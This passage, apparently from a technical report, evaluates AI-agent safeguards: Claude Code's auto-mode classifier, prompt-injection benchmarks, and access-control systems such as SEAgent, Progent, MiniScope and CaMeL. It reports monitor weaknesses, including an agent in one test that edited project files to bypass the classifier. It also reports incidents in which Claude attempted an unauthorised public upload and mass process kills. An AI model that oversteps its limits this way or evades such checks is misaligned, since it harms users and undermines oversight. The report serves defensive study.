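The second stage reduces false blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 legitimate calls, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. Precision is much higher with both stages. In the odds formula from the third section, a flag from the first stage alone multiplies the odds of an overeager action by 0.934 / 0.085, or about 11, while a block from both stages multiplies them by 0.83 / 0.004, or about 208.

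The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only about nine misses among 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and a classifier might find those harder to catch too.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. Its later documentation, *Permission modes*, sets a stricter rule for consent. Telling the agent "you can force-push" no longer clears a block unless the user also names the branch.

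### Most blocks are still false

The base-rate problem still applies to the classifier. The table applies Anthropic's figures to a million actions at several assumed base rates. The last rate is the one for the invented fleet.

| Overeager actions | Correct blocks | False blocks | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 1,700 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 170 | 17% |
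| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 17 | 2.0% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 17 | 4,000 | 3 | 0.4% |

The small sample of overeager actions hardly affects these precision figures. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, precision is 15% when the classifier misses 30% of overeager actions and 18% when it misses 9%. The base rate affects precision far more, but Anthropic doesn't publish it.

If analysts spent ten minutes on each false block, 4,000 false blocks would take them about 670 hours. In auto mode, the agent receives the refusal instead of an analyst, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. Anthropic reports that a false block makes the agent retry once and that the agent usually finds another way. The agent makes about five unnecessary retries for each overeager action stopped if one action in 1,000 is overeager, and about 48 if one in 10,000 is.

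A false block is more disruptive when no other route exists, because the agent then needs the user's help. Auto mode also returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 legitimate actions to reach 20 false blocks. Three in a row would be extremely rare if errors were independent, but an agent that retries nearly the same command will probably be blocked again.

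### An independent test on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on requests that left the target or scope unclear. They wrote 128 prompts about deleting git branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how specific they were, how many targets the wording could cover and whether the targets were in a high-impact area such as production. They used a fixed rule to decide which targets each prompt authorised. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covered job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s.

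An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the prompts in simulated systems. It attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Authorised actions | 22 | 89 | 111 |

Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%) and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. It blocked almost the same share of both groups, so a block did not indicate whether an action was authorised. The results varied by task. For cancelled jobs, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unauthorised actions and 6 of 57 authorised ones. For service restarts, it blocked 1 of 4 unauthorised actions and 13 of 40 authorised ones, partly because the agent retried blocked restarts one at a time.

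File edits account for some of the misses. The agent made 93 of its 253 changes by editing files inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. Of these edits, 51 were unauthorised, nearly all in the task about stored files. When the agent couldn't find the usual deletion command, it edited the project file that listed the stored files, and in the simulation this removed them. Editing a local list would not normally delete anything from a real cloud account. But at some companies, project files control live systems, and an automatic process may apply any edit to those systems. According to the later documentation, edits to certain protected files go to the classifier, but edits to ordinary project files still bypass it.

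Even without the file edits, the results are much worse than Anthropic's. Among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 authorised ones (31.9%). Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and do not claim that Anthropic's figures are wrong. Anthropic's 10,000 calls came from ordinary work, in which most legitimate actions probably look nothing like dangerous ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. The classifier may need ownership information to choose between two jobs with similar names, but it isn't given the query results that contain this information.

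The classifier also seemed to respond more to the size of an action than to whether it was authorised. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the prompt named one target and 77.6% when the wording covered many, although differences between the tasks explain part of this gap. For high-impact targets, the miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the share of authorised actions blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

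Ji and colleagues ran each prompt once, with one model, and used Claude Opus to label the actions. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. They also tested the classifier as it was in April. Anthropic has since switched the classifier to Claude Sonnet 5 by default and given it more information. For example, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the classifier is now told whether there is any.

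### When the command hides its effect

A classifier can interpret the user's request correctly and still be unable to predict what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent runs "make clean", whose effect depends on instructions in a project file. In one project it deletes only the build files, and in another it deletes the source code and its history. A classifier that receives only the request and the command has the same input in both cases.

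Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on two sets of tasks in October 2026. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks in which carrying out a reasonable request carelessly would cause harm. The second has 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these 102 tasks is paired with one that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

They compared auto mode with their own system, Caper, which first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project. Caper records the files changed, secrets read and connections attempted, and a language model compares this record with the request. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the project to its earlier state. The table shows the results when both systems ran inside Claude Code with the same agent and approving model.

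| Measure | Auto mode | Caper |
|---|---|---|
| SABER tasks that ended in harm | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | 62.7% | 6.9% |
| Harmless twins with a blocked command | 3.9% | 2.0% |

The model approving actions in this test was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results do not measure Anthropic's own classifier. They also count harmed tasks rather than missed actions, and an agent sometimes avoids harm even when none of its actions are blocked.

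Reading the user's request helps a classifier most when it also has a record of what the action does. When Wu and colleagues gave their approving model the full conversation but no record of effects, it allowed harm in only 17.6% of the hidden-harm tasks, but it also blocked 61.8% of the matching harmless tasks. Adding the record reduced these figures to 7.8% and 1.0%.

Wu and colleagues built both Caper and the hidden-harm tasks, so the tasks favour their approach. Caper also can't reverse anything that happens outside the isolated copy, so it disconnects the copy from the network. This makes it a poor fit for many forms of privilege escalation. For example, an agent can't try out a role assignment in a real cloud account and then undo it, because the role may already have been used.

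### Comparing flagged sessions

Tests of single actions don't show whether auto mode prevents harm in real work. Anthropic addressed this question in August 2026 with the flagged sessions mentioned in the second section. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious unrequested harm, with a severity of 7 or more, was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). Manual approval also had the higher rate at every other severity level.

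The comparison includes only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, so it could show a difference even if both modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and 100 of them contain serious harm. The safety system flags all the harmful sessions and some harmless ones, for a total of 1,600 manual sessions and 4,200 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, although the true rate is 0.1% in both modes. The system might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode if those sessions run longer and include more actions. But longer sessions also give the agent more chances to do harm, which would make auto mode look worse.

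Users also chose their own mode, and their choice may depend on the work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a cloud engineer at Gusto describes leaving auto mode whenever he works on production infrastructure so that he can check each call by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious damage. A fairer test would randomly assign the mode for similar tasks and count harm in all sessions.

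Anthropic also does not say whether it checked the model's scores against human judgements or how many sessions the model graded, so the uncertainty in the two percentages is unknown. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer than routine clicking, but it can't show how much safer, or whether the classifier caused the difference.

### Why a classifier is not a security boundary

A security boundary should stop a forbidden action every time, even when someone is trying to get past it. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) argues that a language model can't offer this because protections based on AI are "non-deterministic by nature". He prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. He also points out that auto mode lets an agent install a project's declared packages, so it would not protect a user if an attacker had tampered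 with one of them.

Anthropic's tests with deliberate attacks partly support the objection. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

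An attacker may also get several attempts. If each had an independent 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 20% over three attempts and 77% over twenty. Repeated attempts are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. The limits on consecutive and total blocks exist partly to stop such attempts, but they work by bringing in the user. According to the current documentation, Claude keeps working after it reaches a limit in an unattended run, although the blocked action does not execute.

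We can learn little about the classifier from another evaluation, because almost no attacks succeeded even without it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models, and none of the attacks succeeded in auto mode. But when the same company tested Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average.

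Restrictions that the user states in the conversation can also fail. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block any push. However, it rereads the conversation each time, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If the shortening removes the message, the restriction can be lost. Anthropic advises users who need a hard guarantee to write a deny rule, which Claude Code applies in every mode.

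Fixed rules can't check whether a permitted action serves the user's request. A sandbox that lets an agent reach the code server will let it delete a colleague's branch as easily as its user's. A classifier that reads the request might detect the difference, so it can supplement the sandbox but not replace it.

Anthropic states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so manual approval helps only if the user reads each prompt carefully.

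## What can access control prevent, and what does it cost?

Access control checks each action against fixed rules before the action runs, so its decisions don't depend on how persuasive a request is. If the rules bar an agent from paying invoices, a malicious email may convince the agent to try, but the payment will fail. The hard part is writing rules that stop the wrong actions without also stopping much of the agent's work.

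### Three principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles, and three of them matter most for agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the rights their job requires. Denial by default means that the system refuses any action that no rule permits. If an administrator forgets a rule, legitimate work stops and someone complains, whereas in a system that allows actions by default, a forgotten rule leaves a gap that may go unnoticed. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access, because an administrator may have withdrawn a right since the last check.

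Agent software often lacks complete mediation. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks, the software that developers use to build agents. The frameworks let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default they don't authorise each call. If the developer adds a payment tool, the agent can request a payment of any amount to any account unless someone adds a further check.

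Least privilege also takes more work for an agent than for a conventional program. Surapani and colleagues say a developer has to apply it at five levels. For an agent that summarises invoices, the developer should leave the payment tool off the agent's list of tools, allow the invoice tool only at steps that need it, and limit its arguments to the right supplier. The tool should return totals without bank details, and any helper agent should receive only the access its subtask requires.

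### One agent under four models

Suppose a company wants an agent to read invoices but not pay them. It could write that rule in several ways.

In role-based control, an administrator creates an invoice-reader role and assigns it to the agent's account. The right to make payments belongs to a different role, so the system refuses any payment the agent attempts. Roles are easy to review but coarse. The invoice-reader role lets the agent read every invoice, including those it has no reason to read. If the agent needs to make one payment, the quickest solution is to assign it the payments role, which it may keep for later tasks.

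Attribute-based access control decides whether to allow a request by checking properties of the agent, the resource and the situation. For example, a rule could let the agent read an invoice only if the invoice belongs to the finance department and the user who started the session works there. This avoids creating a new role for every combination of attributes, but it depends on the attributes being accurate, so the agent could read a confidential contract that someone misfiled as a finance invoice.

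Under mandatory access control, the organisation sets rules that users and resource owners can't override. Without such rules, a manager who has the right to pay invoices might be able to pass that right to the agent. A mandatory rule could bar any payment once the agent has read outside email in that session, even if the manager had permitted the payment.

In capability-based control, the agent holds unforgeable references, each for a specific operation on a specific resource. An agent that holds only a reference for reading the invoice folder can't make a valid request to the payment service. This also helps with the confused deputy problem, because a program has to present the reference for each action and can't draw on all its rights at once. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent that works this way. The system sets a ceiling on the agent's authority for the whole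 task before the agent reads any project text or tool output, so instructions planted there can't influence the ceiling. Helper agents can derive their authority only from within that ceiling.

OAuth, the usual authorisation standard on the web, is coarser than any of this. It lets users give an application access to their accounts without sharing a password. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that it grants an operation such as "transfer", not a specific transfer such as $100 to Bob. An agent with permission to pay one invoice can therefore pay others. *PAuth* proposes deriving the specific permission from the user's request. Surapani and colleagues warn that such requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

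### Two formal limits

A company might want to prove that an agent can never obtain the right to make payments. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They represented permissions as a table with a row for each identity, a column for each resource and a list of rights in each cell. Commands change the table if certain rights are present. For example, the owner of a file can give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't contain it before.

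They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a given right can leak. This is because someone could write commands that make the table imitate any computer program, with the right leaking only if the program stops. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

A company may still be able to check its own permissions, because restricted systems are easier to analyse. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that whether a right can leak is decidable if each command makes only one change to the permissions table. It is also decidable if no command creates new identities or resources, although the calculation may take impractically long. A company that lets agents create accounts and helper agents and pass rights to them gives up these restrictions, and may no longer be able to prove that a right can't leak.

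Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program run and stop it before a forbidden step. A safety property is a rule whose violation happens at an identifiable point and can't be repaired later. "Never pay an invoice" is a safety property, but "summarise every invoice eventually" is not, because the summary could always still arrive. A system that can also change the agent's actions, or analyse its program beforehand, can enforce some other rules.

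A monitor also cannot enforce strict confidentiality directly, because it observes only one run. Showing that a secret had no influence on what an agent published would require comparing the publication with what the agent would have written without the secret. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no publishing after reading a confidential file. Such a rule prevents the leak but also blocks harmless publications, so it has false positives even when the software works perfectly.

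### How SEAgent works

Ji and colleagues published SEAgent, the enforcement system from the first section, in January 2026. It combines mandatory access rules with attributes and tracks information as it moves between tools and agents.

Before the agent starts, each tool gets five labels: whether it acts on something local, external or physical; whether it reads, writes or executes; whether its sensitivity is low, moderate or high; whether its output is trusted or unfiltered; and whether that output is general or personal. Agents and document databases also get labels. In the evaluation, OpenAI's o1 model drafted the labels and people corrected them. On a set of 80 tools, the model and the people agreed closely overall but less closely on sensitivity. For example, the model rated the sensitivity of a tool that opens web pages as low, but people rated it as moderate because the tool could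 lead a user to a phishing site.

SEAgent then builds a graph during the task, starting with an arrow from the user to the agent. Each tool call adds an arrow to the tool, and each result adds an arrow back. Messages between agents and retrievals from databases add arrows too. In one example, a user asks an agent to read a new text message, which contains an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall Slack. If the first agent passes the instruction on, the graph shows a path from the user through both agents to the uninstall tool.

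Each SEAgent policy combines a path with conditions on the labels and an action to take. The main policy in the evaluation blocks a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity if information flows to it from an external tool with unfiltered output. Other policies cover unfiltered databases, untrusted agents, and sensitive personal data flowing to an email tool.

When the agent calls a tool, SEAgent checks the most specific policies first and applies the first one that matches. It can block the call, allow it or ask the user, who can refuse, allow the call once or create a permanent exception for that pattern. Calls that match no policy are allowed by default, so SEAgent depends on someone having anticipated each dangerous path.

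### SEAgent's results

No attack succeeded against SEAgent on InjecAgent or AgentDojo, two prompt injection benchmarks. On AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an agent with no protection and 0.8% against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence.

Ji and colleagues used a third benchmark, API-Bank, to measure the effect on ordinary work. The table shows the share of tool calls that were correct and the share of harmless tasks that SEAgent flagged as attacks.

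| Tools in the task | Correct calls: no protection | Correct calls: SEAgent | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 0% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 5.1% |

The 5.1% comes from two false positives, so the true rate for such tasks is very uncertain. SEAgent's memory component, which it needs for conversations with several requests, was off in this test. In a second test with the component on, average correctness was 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues consider this difference modest, but on two-tool tasks correctness fell from 74.4% to 50.0%.

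In both false positives, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. That would remove the false positives, but it would also let planted instructions through, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

The 0% attack rate comes from AgentDojo and the low false-positive rate from API-Bank. No test measures how much of AgentDojo's legitimate work the same policies would block. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in the latest email. The inbox is external and unfiltered, and paying is a highly sensitive action, so the main policy would block the payment the user requested. A company whose agents often act on incoming messages should expect many more blocks than the API-Bank result suggests, unless it writes exceptions.

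There is less evidence on systems with several agents. Ji and colleagues showed that SEAgent stops the attack on the smart lock, but only in a case study. They also ran a larger benchmark with several agents, but without the labels and policies, so its task-success figures don't measure the effect of blocking.

### Does escalation need an attacker?

Parkinson and colleagues note that over-privileged choices were common across the eleven models in the original ToolPrivBench study, even though the benchmark contains no attacker. This contradicts the assumption in SEAgent's design that agents escalate only when adversarial input prompts them.

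The assumption leaves out cases like two further incidents inside Anthropic, in which the company mentions no attacker. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The permission classifier blocked Claude's actions in both cases.

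The policies that Ji and colleagues tested would probably have allowed both actions. Those policies check for information from an unfiltered source, and an internal report or a list of running jobs would normally count as trusted. The policy on personal data covers only the tool that sends email, so it would not stop publishing on a website. A company could add a policy that asks the user before any highly sensitive action, but the user would also be asked about legitimate ones.

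This weakness is limited to SEAgent's policies. A rule that bars the agent from the public site works equally well whether the agent is hijacked or overeager. The assumption matters because it determines which rules people think to write.

### Progent: a model writes the rules

The systems Progent, MiniScope and CaMeL also restrict tool calls, but they differ in who writes the rules and when.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write rules for each task, based on the user's request and the available tools. Each rule allows or forbids a tool, with conditions on its arguments. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

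An agent often learns which permissions it needs only during the task. In one example, a user asks it to follow the instructions in an email from Alice. The first rules let it search only for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. After the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rule so that the agent can message only that person. One of the emails the agent reads contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, which would require permission to send email.

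Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each proposed set of rules with the current one. If the new rules allow only calls that the current rules already allow, Progent adopts them automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval, so a hijacked model that proposes new powers for itself can't adopt them unnoticed.

The solver can prove that an update widens the rules, but it can't determine whether the rules should be widened. In the example, the legitimate request to use Slack and the malicious request to send email both come from emails and both widen the rules, so whoever approves changes has to tell them apart. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

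On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the share was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Shi and colleagues report little or no loss in completed tasks. In these tests they approved every rule change automatically, to represent a careless user, so the results mostly reflect how well the model wrote the rules. With the initial rules alone, 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every later expansion, no attack succeeded.

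Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could identify the malicious tools without knowing in advance which tools to trust. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that writing them by hand is error-prone.

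### MiniScope: the user approves a scope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes its permission groups from the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already define, so nobody has to write rules. It treats a scope that covers more tools as more sensitive. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope calculates the least sensitive set of scopes that covers every tool in the plan, and the user approves any scope the agent doesn't already have. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and forwards only permitted calls.

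Calculating the scopes works better than asking a language model for them. Commercial models found the smallest set of scopes in 70% to 83% of cases, and open models in 20% to 34%. The calculation also identified six real connectors with more permission than they needed.

However, there may not be a single smallest set. Suppose two scopes both let an agent read a calendar, but one also gives access to the contact list and the other to the calendar's sharing settings. Neither scope contains the other, so the choice depends on how the system weighs contacts against settings. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues use a cost model to choose and don't discuss whether the answer is unique.

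MiniScope's main drawback is that it interrupts users for confirmation. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. Its security also depends on users making sensible decisions, which is doubtful when people approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. MiniScope gives no protection within a scope, so if the user lets the agent send email, it won't prevent the agent from sending the wrong email.

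### CaMeL: a plan fixed in advance

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which divides the work between two language models. One reads the user's request and writes a program that calls the tools. The other processes untrusted text, such as emails, but can't call tools. Text in an email therefore can't add a step to the program. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against human-written rules for the tools.

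An attacker can still influence the data that the program uses. In a scenario from Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asked an agent to let his daughter in, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added a different ID to the message, and CaMeL gave the attacker access. A rule could reject any ID that comes from a message, but it would also block the homeowner's request.

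Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. CaMeL also needs more documentation, because the first model writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any and so must know the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the system to several agents, reports that developers had to add these formats to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results. The paper describes this as modest work that a developer does once for each set of tools.

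The table compares the four systems. The costs come from different tests and can't be used to rank them.

| System | Who writes the rules | When the rules are fixed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | Developers or administrators | Before the agent starts, apart from exceptions that users add | Correct calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3% with memory on |
| Progent | A language model, with optional permanent rules from people | They narrow automatically during the task and widen only with approval | 6% of updates needed approval |
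| MiniScope | The services' existing scopes, with the user's approval | They grow as the user approves more scopes | Confirmation rate of 18% to 60% in a simulation |
| CaMeL | A language model writes the plan and people write the data rules | Before the agent reads outside data | Completed tasks fell from 84% to 77% |

### Short-lived credentials

Checking every call doesn't ensure least privilege over time, and *CreepScope* (2026) treats the two as separate properties. For example, an agent might receive access to a payroll folder to prepare one report. Six months later, it still correctly passes every check, although it no longer needs the access.

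In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan observes that companies typically give an agent every credential its role might need, for every task. He proposes choosing the credentials for each task instead. An agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however well it reasons or hides its behaviour.

A short-lived credential limits the damage if the agent leaks it or leaves it in a file. A thief who copies a 90-day token at a random moment in its life can use it for 45 days on average, compared with seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute token. Short lifetimes also make an agent less likely to find a working token when it searches old configuration files.

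Expiry doesn't prevent misuse while the token is valid, and an agent can make hundreds of payments in 15 minutes. Long tasks need new tokens, and if the system issues one whenever the agent asks, the agent has permanent access in practice. Expiry limits access during a long task only if the system checks at each renewal whether the task still needs it, and a mistake in that check can stop the job halfway.

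### Sandboxes

A sandbox sets fixed limits on the files and network connections an agent can use. The limits apply to programs the agent starts as well as to its own tool calls. This matters for coding agents because one permitted command may run thousands of lines of someone else's code. Willison gives the example of LiteLLM, a software package hit by a supply-chain attack in March 2026. If an agent installed a compromised package inside a sandbox, the package could reach only the files and servers that the sandbox allowed.

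A sandbox could allow the invoice agent to connect to the invoice store and block it from the payment server. But many accounting services handle invoices and payments at the same address, so a rule based only on addresses must allow both or block both. With such a service, the company still needs a permission inside it that separates reading invoices from making payments.

### Preventive checks also have false positives

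Even an exact rule can block harmless actions. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when circumstances change between an agent's decision and its action. For example, an agent reads that a manager has approved a new role for an employee. Before the agent assigns the role, the manager might withdraw the approval, or a routine audit might update the employee's record. The assignment is unsafe only if the manager has withdrawn the approval.

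One study simulated changes in system state for sixteen operations in a PostgreSQL database and compared several guards that run when an operation writes its data. One guard blocks the action if anything in the system has changed. Another blocks it if the affected record has a new version number. A third rechecks the specific conditions that make the action safe, such as whether the approval is still valid.

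| Guard | Harmless changes that led to a block | Unsafe actions allowed under the listed conditions | Unlisted hazards allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change in the system | 100% | 0% | 2 of 5 |
| New version of the record | 80% | 0% | 2 of 5 |
| Specific conditions | 0% | 0% | 5 of 5 |

The guard with specific conditions seems to stop every hazard its author listed, but all five unlisted hazards got past it, including a role assignment made after the approval had expired. The cruder guards blocked three of the five because those three also changed the record.

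These percentages come from a scripted test of outdated information, so they don't estimate false positives for permissions in general. The rate of unnecessary blocks also depends on how often harmless changes occur. When Zheng and colleagues increased the share of harmless updates from 10% to 70% in a busier test, the version guard's unnecessary blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts.

An access check can fail to prevent an unsafe change if it runs too early. In one design, a separate service confirmed the authorisation and the database made the change afterwards. In 9.1% of scripted cases, someone withdrew the authorisation between these two steps and the unsafe change still went through. Complete mediation therefore requires a check at the moment of the action, which is difficult when permissions and data are in different systems.

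The explanation for a block also affects what the agent does next. When Zheng and colleagues told agents only that the version had changed, and let them read a possibly outdated copy of the record, the agents retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks. When they told agents which condition had failed and gave its current value, the share fell to 1.6%. The guard must still block any retry, but a clear message saves time and gives the agent less reason to look for a way around the block.

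### Rules that widen under pressure

All of these systems need upkeep. SEAgent gives each tool five labels, so labelling 80 tools takes 400 decisions, and each new tool adds five more. If a tool changes so that it can write as well as read, someone has to notice and relabel it. An outdated label may leave a dangerous path open without producing any error.

When an access rule is too strict, it interrupts people's work, and the quickest fix is to loosen it. People then have little reason to tighten it again, as with the exclusions in SigmaHQ's detection rules. SEAgent's option to always allow a pattern makes loosening easy. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that agents start with minimal scopes and request more when necessary. That is sensible at the start, but agents will accumulate access unless something also removes it.

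Many Claude Code users have loosened its permission checks or turned them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command (see the section on alerts). Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point turned permission checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

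These figures describe permissions and don't measure damage. Many users may work on projects where a mistake would do little harm, or run the agent inside a sandbox. But the figures suggest that a strict system can end up weaker than a moderate one if people can switch it off. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

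An organisation can stop users from loosening some rules. Progent lets administrators set permanent rules that no task-specific policy can override, and the strictest category in auto mode works similarly. For example, to send secrets outside the company, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Such rules need to be few and carefully chosen, because users blocked by a mistaken one have no quick way around it.

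### Misuse within permitted authority

Access control can't prevent an agent from misusing authority that its task requires. If an agent has to choose a product, an attacker can plant text that makes it favour one over equally valid alternatives. Shi and colleagues place this kind of manipulation outside Progent's scope, along with attacks that change only what the agent writes.

An agent can also choose badly without any attacker. Parkinson and colleagues point out that enforcement limits what an agent may do but doesn't determine which permitted tool it chooses. If an agent has one tool for editing a single record and another for editing the whole database, the rules permit either. The company could remove the second tool, but then the agent couldn't do the occasional job that needs it.

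Access control can prevent some combinations of permitted actions. Noyan's proposal includes rules that forbid specific combinations, such as reading customer records and sending outside email in the same task. These rules work only for combinations that someone has thought of, and they also block any legitimate task that needs a forbidden combination.

The invoice agent could cause harm without using the payment service. A supplier could hide text in an invoice that makes the agent report the wrong bank details in its summary, and an employee might then pay the money into that account. The agent would have read a file it had permission to read and answered the user who asked. Someone would have to compare the summary with the invoice to discover the problem.

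## When should an action be blocked, and when only watched?

A company can block an agent's action before it runs, or let it run and rely on someone to notice any harm. Blocking prevents the harm but sometimes stops legitimate work. Watching avoids those interruptions, but it reduces the harm only if someone notices in time. The better choice depends on how likely the action is to be harmful, how severe the harm would be, and how much of it could be undone after a later review.

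### Comparing the costs

Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful action runs, and *C* the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Reviewing an action afterwards costs *k* and recovers a share *r* of any loss. (In the third section, *r* stood for recall.) The expected costs are:

- blocking: (1 − *p*)*C*
- allowing without review: *pL*
- allowing with review: *k* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*

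Two invented cases show how much the answer can vary. In both, *p* is 2%, wrongly blocking an action costs $5 and reviewing one costs $15. In the first, an agent tries to delete a database that has no backup, and a wrongful deletion would cost $50,000. In the second, it tries to edit a record. A bad edit would cost $200, but a reviewer could recover 90% of that.

| Action | Block | Allow | Allow and review |
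|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the database | $4.90 | $1,000 | $1,015 |
| Edit the record | $4.90 | $4.00 | $15.40 |

The company should block the deletion. Reviewing it afterwards would add $15 and recover nothing. Allowing the edit is slightly cheaper than blocking it, and reviewing every edit would cost almost four times as much as accepting the occasional mistake.

Blocking is cheaper than allowing without review when (1 − *p*)*C* < *pL*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *C* < *p*(*C* + *L*), so the company should block when:

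*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The threshold for blocking is 5/50,005, or about 0.01%, for the database and 5/205, or about 2.4%, for the edit. A rough estimate of *p* is good enough for the database, because blocking is right whenever *p* is above about 0.01%.

A company can also use the threshold to decide how to respond to alerts that are mostly false. In the invented fleet, 1.8% of alerts are real. If an alert flags the database deletion, allowing it has an expected cost of $884 and blocking it $4.91, so the company should block it. If the alert flags the edit, allowing it has an expected cost of $3.54, less than the cost of blocking it, so the company should let it run. This assumes that alerts about deletions and edits are equally likely to be real, which a company would need to check.

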